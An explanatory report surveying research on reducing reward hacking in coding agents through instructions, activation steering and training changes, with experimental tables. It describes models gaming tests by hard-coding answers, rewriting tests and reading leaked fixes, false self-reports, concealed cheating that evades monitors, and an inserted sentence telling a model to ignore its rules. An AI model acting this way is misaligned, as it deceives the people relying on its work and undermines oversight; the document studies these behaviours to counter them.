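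## Comparing decoding with instructions and activation steering

The warnings in Vaid's experiment reduced cheating by changing what the agents read, with no change to the decoder. Anyone who runs an agent can similarly add instructions against cheating. If the model's weights are open, they can also use activation steering, which changes the model's internal numerical state while it generates text. Like decoding rules, both methods leave the weights unchanged. In a test on coding agents published in October 2026, each method nearly eliminated cheating, but the test covered only one model.

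### What steering changes

At each position in the text, a model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and adds to. The logits are a readout of this list after the last layer. If h is the final list and wᵢ holds the readout weights for token i, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

zᵢ = wᵢ · h

Activation addition, the simplest kind of steering, adds a fixed direction v, multiplied by a strength s, to the activations. If applied after the last layer, it would just be a logit bias, because it would change each token's logit by the same amount, s × (wᵢ · v), at every step. Here wᵢ is the list of output weights for token i, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

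Adding the direction halfway through the model changes the activations that the remaining layers compute with, so the effect on the logits depends on the context. The model also computes later tokens partly from its activations at earlier positions. Steering can therefore affect later text even when the decoder picks the same token, whereas a logit rule affects later text only if it changes the token.

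Activation steering is useful against cheating because there is no list of tokens to penalise. For example, a line of code that returns a fixed value for one input may be a memorised test answer or a legitimate special case. Like a logit bias, steering doesn't look ahead, but it can work if the model's current activations already reflect where the answer is heading.

Language models do seem to contain activation directions that affect whether they cheat. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks with impossible requirements. In one example, activity along a direction associated with desperation rose as the model's attempts failed, until it found a shortcut that passed the tests. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less often.

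### Steering towards true answers

An early version of this idea was inference-time intervention. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B. (Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier positions.) The best head allowed 83.3% accuracy. For each of the most accurate heads, they then changed the output a during generation to

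a + α × σ × θ

Here θ is a direction that separates true from false answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the strength.

The classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model was when it wrote answers. Li and colleagues interpreted this as a gap between what a model "knows" and what it outputs. Part of the gap may instead arise because a classifier that guesses between true and false is right half the time, and because judging a finished answer is easier than writing one.

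On Alpaca, an early LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. A higher α made answers more truthful but less helpful. The directions came from TruthfulQA, the question set also used for the main test, and the gains on three other tests were smaller.

Later work measured honesty separately from truthfulness. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie when a prompt pressures them to. Most frontier models that scored well on truthfulness still had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spread the steering over many layers, which improved honesty on MASK more than steering a single layer did in six of the seven open models tested. These results are closer to what a user of agents wants, but they don't cover a model's reports about its own work.

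### Finding a direction for cheating

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, steered a Qwen3.5-27B agent while it worked on the contradictory coding tasks from ImpossibleBench. They began with 103 of the agent's runs, 42 of which had ended in a successful cheat. The runs lasted up to 120 turns and averaged about 80,000 tokens. Another model, GLM-5, labelled sentences in which the agent was heading towards a cheat and sentences in which it declined to cheat, for example by accepting that a test would fail.

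They calculated the main steering direction from 24 of the cheating runs:

1. Average the activations at layer 35, near the middle of the model, over each sentence.
2. Within each run, subtract the average of all the other sentences from the average of the cheating sentences.
3. Average these differences over the runs to get a cheating direction, v_h.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the declining sentences to get v_d.
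5. Scale both directions to length 1, subtract the second from the first and scale the result to length 1.

The resulting direction, u, points towards cheating. When u was translated into vocabulary words, the top ones included "trick" and "disguised", while the opposite direction gave words such as "confirm" and "correct".

Meek and colleagues also used optimisation to train directions that made the model less likely to write 108 sentences committing to a cheat, and more likely to write sentences committing to an honest submission. They derived another direction from moments when the model cited written rules against cheating.

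They applied the directions in two main ways. If p = v · h measures how far the activations lie along a direction, the formulas are

addition: h ← h + s × v

capping: h ← h − max(0, p − τ) × v

Addition shifts every token's p value by the same amount. Capping lowers p to the threshold τ only when p exceeds τ. Suppose three tokens have p values of −10, −3 and 5. A cap of −4 leaves the first unchanged, lowers the second by 1 and lowers the third by 9. Adding u with s = −4 lowers all three by 4, which leaves the third at 1.

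Capping suits the pattern Meek and colleagues saw before cheating. The highest recent value of p predicted a cheating edit better than the average did, which suggests short spikes rather than a steady drift. The technique comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which set a minimum instead of a cap to keep models close to their usual assistant character. This cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues had to apply the minimum at several layers at once, while Meek and colleagues needed to cap only one.

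### Results with steering and with an instruction

The test used 30 impossible tasks and the 30 original, solvable versions. The model attempted each one twice, so every percentage below comes from 60 runs. The table shows a selection from 20 steering settings.

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written instruction | 2% | 78% | 77% |
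| Cap on u at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap on u at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap on u at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Addition of u, s = −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Optimised direction, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimised direction, addition, s = 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rule-citing direction, minimum of 10 | 20% | 62% | 78% |

Fifteen of the 20 settings cut the hack rate to between 0% and 3%. The exceptions were the two mildest caps and the three settings that imposed a minimum on the rule-citing direction. Addition worked at least as well as capping here, although capping is supposed to disturb the model less.

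The written instruction did about as well as steering on the hack rate. With the instruction, the model cheated in one of 60 runs, so no method could beat it by more than one run. The evidence for an advantage from steering is stronger on honest submissions, where the strongest optimised direction reached 95%, ten more runs than the instruction. However, that is the best result from many settings, and the direction was trained on sentences that included an explicit instruction to submit honestly if the task was impossible.

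The model kept most of its programming ability in the 15 steering settings that nearly eliminated cheating. It solved an average of 72% of the original tasks in those settings, compared with 75% without steering. Individual settings ranged from 63% to 82%, but the difference between 75% and 82% is only four runs, too few to show that steering improved the model's programming.

Sentences that decline to cheat often come just before the model gives up on passing the tests and submits, so steering away from u also pushes the model towards submitting. This is right for an impossible task, but on a difficult task with many parts it might make the agent shirk by stopping too soon. Solve rates on short programming problems show no large effect of this kind, and nobody has tested it on long ones.

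The evidence comes from one model and a small number of labelled runs. GLM-5's labels for cheating sentences had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 would be perfect. Errors in those labels could make the steering directions less accurate. GLM-5 also judged which submissions were honest, whereas the hack rate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026), which also subtracts a cheating direction from agents' activations, presents the technique as a way to probe behaviour and not as a complete remedy.

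### Would the instruction hold up?

The instruction against cheating was detailed. It listed forbidden tricks, such as hard-coding expected outputs and using hidden state to answer the same call differently, and ruled out urgency and other instructions as excuses. If the tests contradicted the specification, the model had to report this and still submit a solution faithful to the specification. It also had to state whether the tests and specification conflicted before each attempt and after every failed test.

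Meek and colleagues expect instructions like this to weaken over long tasks. Agent tools often summarise older text, which can drop the rules or make them less precise. Models also tend to follow instructions less reliably as the text grows, and agents working in groups may receive conflicting instructions. These concerns are reasonable, but the study doesn't measure this decline. Its runs were already longer than those in most tests, and the instruction still worked. Making the model restate the rules after each failure may have helped by keeping them in the recent text.

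They did test a direct contradiction by adding a sentence, supposedly from the task's owner, saying that the only goal was to make the tests pass and that any rule preventing this should be ignored. This undid most of the instruction's benefit. But they didn't run the steered model with the same sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that steering is more robust. It is also debatable whether a model is dishonest when it does what the task's owner explicitly asked for.

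### Steering on other kinds of task

Meek and colleagues also tried the directions on 309 requests in ordinary language, from a dataset of tasks that a model can game. The model cheated on 42% of these without steering and 28% with u. The optimised direction from the coding tasks lowered the rate to 23%, but unusable answers rose from 4% to 11%. A newly optimised direction, trained to promote plain refusals to cheat, lowered the rate to 6%, again with 11% unusable. They didn't test instructions alone on these requests, so steering and instructions can't be compared here.

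Meek and colleagues had to change the strengths and thresholds for the new tasks, and used 91 other requests to choose them. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) similarly reports that thresholds set for English do not transfer to other languages. An agent that switches between code, prose and several languages may need more than one cap.

In a third test, the model wrote short stories in which a character would lose something by answering a question honestly. Across six scenarios, the character lied in 33% of stories without steering, 56% with strong steering towards cheating and 27% with equally strong steering away from it. The drop from 33% to 27% is eight stories out of 120, which could be chance. In a scenario about a job candidate with an exaggerated résumé, steering away from cheating raised the rate of lying from 70% to 90%. Because a model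 can write a lying character without being dishonest itself, this test is at best weak evidence that u relates to honesty in general.

### Why instructions failed on an earlier model

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, got a very different result when it used instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints METR's figures.

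| Added instruction | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To solve the task only in ways its designer probably meant | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the script will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The model was probably OpenAI's o3, the main subject of METR's study. All the figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt. If that was the sample size, none of the differences is distinguishable from chance, and the true rate behind a figure of 70% could be between about 48% and 85%. The instructions may have had a modest effect that METR could not detect, but they clearly didn't come close to stopping the cheating.

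The higher starting rate doesn't explain this. In Meek and colleagues' test, the instruction divided the odds of cheating by about 22. The same reduction in odds would lower a starting rate of 80% to about 16%.

The wording is a more likely reason, because METR's additions were general appeals, while the instruction for Qwen named particular tricks and described an acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues found that wording mattered for o3 as well as for GPT-5. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest prompt, and it still did so when they removed the demand to pass the tests. The strictest prompt, which also told it not to shape its code to pass a flawed test, lowered the rate to 33%. Letting o3 flag a task for a human lowered its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 49% to 12%.

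The model matters too, since o3 still cheated on a third of the tasks under the wording that almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* likewise found that o3 cheated by far the most of five models, often despite instructions not to. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but Anthropic's prompt against hacking made only a small difference for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6.

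Finally, the tasks differed. ImpossibleBench tasks contain a contradiction that the model can point out. METR's task, judging from the wording of the Alzheimer's prompt, seems to have been to make a script faster. In such a task, it is harder to tell a clever optimisation from a cheat, and an honest agent has only a slower script to report. Giving the same model both sets of tasks with both sets of instructions would best separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done this.

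Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, provide the broadest evidence that the effect of an instruction depends on the task. They tested frontier models in eight settings, including sales, customer service and coding. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit in each setting reduced cheating for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The instruction nearly eliminated false sales records but had much less effect on code written for faulty tests. They point out that real users rarely know every exploit in advance, so users may not be able to give such a specific instruction.

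Their study tests reasoning effort more directly than the Wordle and multi-step experiments. All six models tested at both low and high effort cheated more overall at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced cheating. Raising effort to prevent shirking could therefore make cheating slightly more common, which is a good reason to also add an instruction against cheating.

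### Access, cost and side effects

Users of closed models can add instructions but can't steer, because steering requires access to the model's activations. Instructions and steering both still need a decoder, and a user with open weights can combine them with any sampling rule.

Si and colleagues timed several methods on Llama 2 7B. The raw times are misleading because the methods changed the length of the answers, so the last column divides time by answer length.

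| Method | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.6 | 324 | 27 |
| Safety instruction | 8.5 | 300 | 28 |
| Activation addition | 10.8 | 403 | 27 |
| Activation editing by projection | 10.2 | 341 | 30 |
| DoLa | 10.4 | 237 | 44 |
| ROSE | 19.3 | 356 | 54 |

Activation addition took almost no extra time per token, and its answers took longer only because they had more tokens. The two decoding methods were much slower because they compute extra predictions at every step.

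Finding the direction is the slow part of steering. The runs that Meek and colleagues started from took about three hours each on a high-end processor, or roughly 300 hours for all 103. A new model needs new runs because its activations don't have the same meaning. An instruction takes a few minutes to write, but a long one adds tokens to every request. Meek and colleagues' instruction also made the model write an analysis before each attempt.

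Steering can make a model's answers much worse if the settings are wrong. Si and colleagues used activation addition with a direction related to flattery to make Llama 3.1 70B more truthful. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.1% to 44.3%, but the average rating of its answers to open-ended requests fell from 8.9 to 6.7. A projection method lowered ratings only slightly on the 7B model but reduced the 70B model's rating to 1.0, which means its answers were useless. Instructions also had side effects. A general safety prompt lowered the 70B model's score on MMLU from 63.8% to 55.7%.

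Some of the most reliable protection against cheating comes from restricting access to the tests, which requires no change to the model or decoder. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the test files reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, although the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the files read-only preserved performance on those tasks and prevented edits to the tests, but agents could still write special cases for the test inputs.

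For most users, it makes sense to restrict access to the tests first, then add an instruction listing the likely shortcuts and how to report failure. Steering is worth the effort of setting up when someone runs an open model on the same kind of task many times and still finds cheating after taking those two steps.

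## What training changes that decoding leaves in place

Decoding rules, instructions and steering don't change the model's weights, so a tendency to cheat that comes from the weights returns as soon as the user stops using these methods. Further training can remove the tendency, but training can also create it, and some attempts to train it away may only teach the model to hide it.

### How a flawed reward teaches a shortcut

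In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A common version called GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The update raises the probability of tokens from attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens from attempts with a negative one.

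Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem. It earns 0.5 for code that runs and another 3 for passing the tests. Fourteen attempts are honest but fail, and two pass by rewriting the tests. The cheating attempts have an advantage of 2.65 and the honest ones −0.38. The update therefore makes cheating and the reasoning that led to it more likely, and honest work less likely.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used these rewards to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on LeetCode programming problems. The models could edit the tests, though no prompt suggested it. In roughly the first ten updates, they often rewrote the tests, but their own code usually failed the new versions. They then went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded. From about the 25th update, they replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail. Both models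 followed this pattern in all five repeats.

Cheating took over because honest success was rare. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, though Llama still ended up cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and both models turned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower. This fits Greenblatt's experience that models tend to skip the parts of a task where they are likely to fail.

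Models can learn to make false reports in the same way. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models answered questions and graded themselves. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim they were right whether or not they were.

A learned shortcut can also affect other behaviour. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

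### Decoding against a trained preference

Lowering a token's logit by 3 divides its odds by about 20. If a single token decides whether an agent cheats, this would cut the 27% hack rate of Meek and colleagues' unsteered Qwen agent to about 2%. But Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time after Wu and Tang's training, and the same logit reduction would lower that only to 98%.

A decoder could block the token, but the model may cheat in another way. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles, where it learned to overwrite the test. On HumanEval's programming problems, it cheated by hard-coding answers to the visible tests, which a rule against overwriting tests would not have stopped. For example, it wrote a "largest divisor" function that always returned 1, because both visible tests expected 1. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests,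 the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

### One shortcut signal, used in two places

Wu and Tang looked for a signal of cheating inside the models. They used 60 pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut, and calculated the average difference in activations. Cheating attempts scored much higher along this direction than honest ones. They then used the signal both to suppress cheating as the model wrote and to change the training update. Each condition was a separate training run:

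| Condition | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Nothing | |
| Suppression | Removes the shortcut component from the activations | While the model writes its training attempts |
| Judge penalty | Penalises attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 thinks are cheating | After each attempt, before the update |
| Additive penalty | Subtracts an amount from the reward if the shortcut score is above average | After each attempt, before the update |
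| Multiplicative penalty | Scales the reward down if the shortcut score is above average | After each attempt, before the update |

Wu and Tang measured the results after training had finished, and they don't say that suppression stayed on for the measurements. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well suppression works on a finished model. It also doesn't test decoding rules, because suppression edits activations, not the sampling rule.

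The next table gives percentages for Phi-4-mini first, then Llama. Wu and Tang measured the hack rate on LeetCode problems with editable tests, and the coding scores with tests the models couldn't edit.

| Tests during training | Condition | Hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | No intervention | 99.9 / 78.9 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 57.3 / 43.2 | 48.2 / 40.2 |
| Editable | Suppression | 72.3 / 53.4 | 6.1 / 3.0 | 60.9 / 44.5 | 49.0 / 40.4 |
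| Editable | Judge penalty | 31.6 / 23.6 | 8.1 / 4.3 | 61.2 / 45.1 | 49.2 / 40.8 |
| Editable | Additive penalty | 64.8 / 47.8 | 4.2 / 3.0 | 58.9 / 43.2 | 48.6 / 40.0 |
| Editable | Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 / 15.1 | 12.0 / 5.1 | 65.2 / 47.6 | 51.0 / 41.8 |
| Fixed | No intervention | 2.5 / 1.9 | 15.2 / 6.8 | 68.2 / 48.7 | 52.4 / 42.2 |
| Fixed | Suppression | 5.3 / 1.0 | 12.6 / 6.6 | 65.2 / 51.2 | 52.4 / 40.0 |
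| Fixed | Judge penalty | 2.9 / 1.6 | 15.0 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 50.0 | 52.4 / 44.0 |
| Fixed | Additive penalty | 4.9 / 1.2 | 12.7 / 6.4 | 65.2 / 48.8 | 52.4 / 42.2 |
| Fixed | Multiplicative penalty | 2.7 / 1.8 | 15.0 / 6.8 | 67.8 / 50.6 | 52.2 / 48.8 |

The multiplicative penalty worked much better than suppression. Wu and Tang attribute this to suppression and the judge acting "only at inference time", but in their own set-up the judge's penalty is part of training. Their explanation also doesn't account for why the additive penalty, which changes the update using the same signal, did only slightly better than suppression.

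The size of the penalty is a better explanation. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the average. For positive z, and at the strength Wu and Tang used, the new rewards are

additive: r − 2z

multiplicative: r × (1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−z)))

A successful cheat earns 3.5. At z = 1, the additive penalty lowers this to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. The multiplicative penalty lowers it to −1.6, so cheating no longer pays. At half the strength, the multiplicative penalty leaves a reward of 0.9, and Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% instead of 24.9%. (Wu and Tang describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt. But all attempts at a problem share a prompt, so they presumably took it from the attempt itself.)

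The penalties also worked on two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the hack rate fell from 79.0% without a penalty to 47.9% with the additive penalty and 18.1% with the multiplicative one, while the LeetCode score rose from 11.5% to 13.2% and 20.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the hack rate fell from 75.2% to 44.0% and 16.0%, while the LeetCode score rose from 14.0% to 16.2% and 24.5%. HumanEval and MBPP scores rose by about 1 point with the additive penalty and 3 to 5 points with the multiplicative one.

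Preventing the models from editing the tests during training worked better than any of the penalties. After training with fixed tests and no penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated on only 2.5% of problems when it could later edit the tests, and it had the best LeetCode score. It cheated on 99.9% after a training run that differed only in letting it edit the tests. This difference is the clearest evidence here that a flawed reward can teach a model to cheat.

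### Learning to cheat from 1.2% of the data

A model can learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers to their arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which the filter could not detect.

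Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but later reached hack rates of 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same data, stayed near zero.

Removing the cheating answers before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked best. The model's hack rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Deducting part of the reward when the model cheated also worked, and honest success kept improving. This penalty requires only software that detects edits to the given files.

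Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which permits the cheating during training. They added a passage to the prompt telling the model that the environment had a loophole and that overriding the test function would make the test pass. With this passage, both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed it after training, the cheating almost disappeared.

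The models had apparently learned to cheat only when told about the loophole. Changing the prompt alone had a much larger effect than changing the temperature in the same environment. But the models can still cheat, so a user who mentions a similar loophole might bring the cheating back. The method also lowered honest success early in training, and honest success only partly recovered later.

### Changes to data and environments for MiMo-V2.6

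*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes Xiaomi's measures against cheating in a full-scale training run. Agents asked to repair open-source projects repeatedly looked up the published fixes. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

Xiaomi first changed the training data. It collected cases where its model had cheated, then had the model find and revise the faulty reasoning step, and trained on the corrected versions before reinforcement learning. Xiaomi says this improved the model's alignment but gives no figure.

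Xiaomi then cleaned the agents' training environments. It deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution, removed later changes from each project's history, and blocked network access to published fixes. A separate "hack agent" searched for remaining ways to cheat and found many that the cleaning had missed. Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found none.

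During training, a grader set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed had used a leaked answer. In the earlier example with 16 attempts, this would give the two cheating attempts the lowest reward instead of the highest. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. It also doesn't show how much each measure helped, because Xiaomi used them together.

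A comparison of smaller runs gives better evidence of the effect of the grader, which also ranked passing solutions by quality. Without the grader, models increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and added speculative code to pass the tests, whereas with it they tended to write smaller patches that kept to the task.

One of Xiaomi's other rewards could encourage shirking. When enough attempts solve a problem, it deducts reward from successful attempts that are much longer than the others. If the tests miss part of a task, the shortest passing attempt may have skipped that part. Xiaomi reduces this risk by having another agent check four attempts at each coding task for wrong solutions that pass the tests.

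### Training a model to admit its shortcuts

Some developers train models to admit shortcuts after taking them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tests that conflicted with the specification. Many of the agents' final reports did not disclose the cheating. In 97% of the episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

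OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a confession, when asked. The confession lists what the answer should have done, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and the confession never changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn the full confession reward by admitting it.

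In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all answers, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, for example, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

The effect of this training is clearest in another OpenAI experiment, in which a model had to write sentences of exact lengths and a weak judge scored them. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. Over training, its true accuracy fell, but its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure. Confession training thus made the model conceal less when asked but did not prevent the cheating, a limit OpenAI also notes.

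In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the newer round, when the model had misbehaved, it was much more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. The improvement could come from more thorough checking as well as greater honesty. Results varied between tests. The model also seemed to get worse at confessing to deliberate underperformance, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

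Two other methods target concealment. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to report their own failings. Interrogating these models detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. This design can reveal what the main model did but can't change it.

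Admissions can still help get more of the work finished if they are acted on. For example, a stop hook could prompt the agent for a confession and send it back to the parts it admits to skipping.

### What decoding has in its favour

A decoding rule needs no retraining, and a user can turn it off if it does harm. Reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model alone, by comparison, cost $2.6 million. A user can also test the rule on a single deployment by running the same weights on the same tasks with and without it. Any reliable difference then comes from the rule. Differences between two trained models are harder to interpret, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

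A decoding rule also can't train the model to evade it. Hochberg (2026) points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that a fix that leaves the weights unchanged puts no selection pressure on the model. This advantage disappears if a developer later trains on the outputs, because cheating that got past the rule could then become more common.

### Signs that a trained fix has moved the problem

Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to show how a penalty could favour concealment. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, and the penalty withholds it when a monitor detects the cheating. If d is the chance of detecting open cheating, d′ the chance of detecting concealed cheating, k the cost of cheating and c the extra cost of concealment, the average payoffs are

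open cheating: 1 − d − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d′ − c − k

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, with k = 0.05 and c = 0.1. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.45. On a task the model can solve, honest work yields 0.7 after a deduction of 0.3 for the work, so the penalty makes honest work the best option. On an impossible task, giving up yields 0, and concealed cheating yields more if the monitor detects less than 85% of it. Nobody has tested these conditions on real language models, but they are a reason to check a trained fix on impossible tasks as well as solvable ones.

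Fewer detections would look like success in either case. Hochberg therefore proposes a second monitor that developers don't use in training or to choose between models. If 10% of runs contain concealed cheating, a training monitor that catches 40% of it flags 4% of runs, and a second monitor that catches 80% flags 8%. A gap like this indicates hidden cheating if the monitors are otherwise equally accurate, but no gap would appear if both missed the same cheats.

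Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs that penalised coding models when a probe of their activations indicated deception. The trained model's probe score was low in 119 runs, but in 75 of those, its solutions passed the visible test at least 10 percentage points more often than they passed all the tests. Some of these gaps may reflect honest failures. Stronger penalties seemed to help overall, since gaps above 30 points occurred in 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty, compared with 21 of 29 separate runs with no penalty.

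A fix can also stop working as training continues. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two versions of a penalty held cheating to a low level for about 300 training steps. After that, one version failed in all three runs and the other failed in one. By step 720, the monitors behind the penalties no longer flagged sample cheats at their original thresholds, even in runs where cheating was still low. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining the reward model on newly discovered tricks did not prevent reward hacking, but penalties that the researchers kept updating reduced it.

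Testing for other kinds of cheating matters too. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty worked at least partly on another kind. They applied it only on the arithmetic puzzles, but as they increased it, the share of cheating among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing HumanEval solutions fell from 38% to 15%.

Finally, a model trained not to cheat may also stop solving tasks honestly. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict prompt against cheating during training, the hack rate fell, but the share of puzzles solved honestly also fell to zero. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more convincing result in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on prompts that invited shortcuts, with a penalty based on the model's activations. Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, the model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed.
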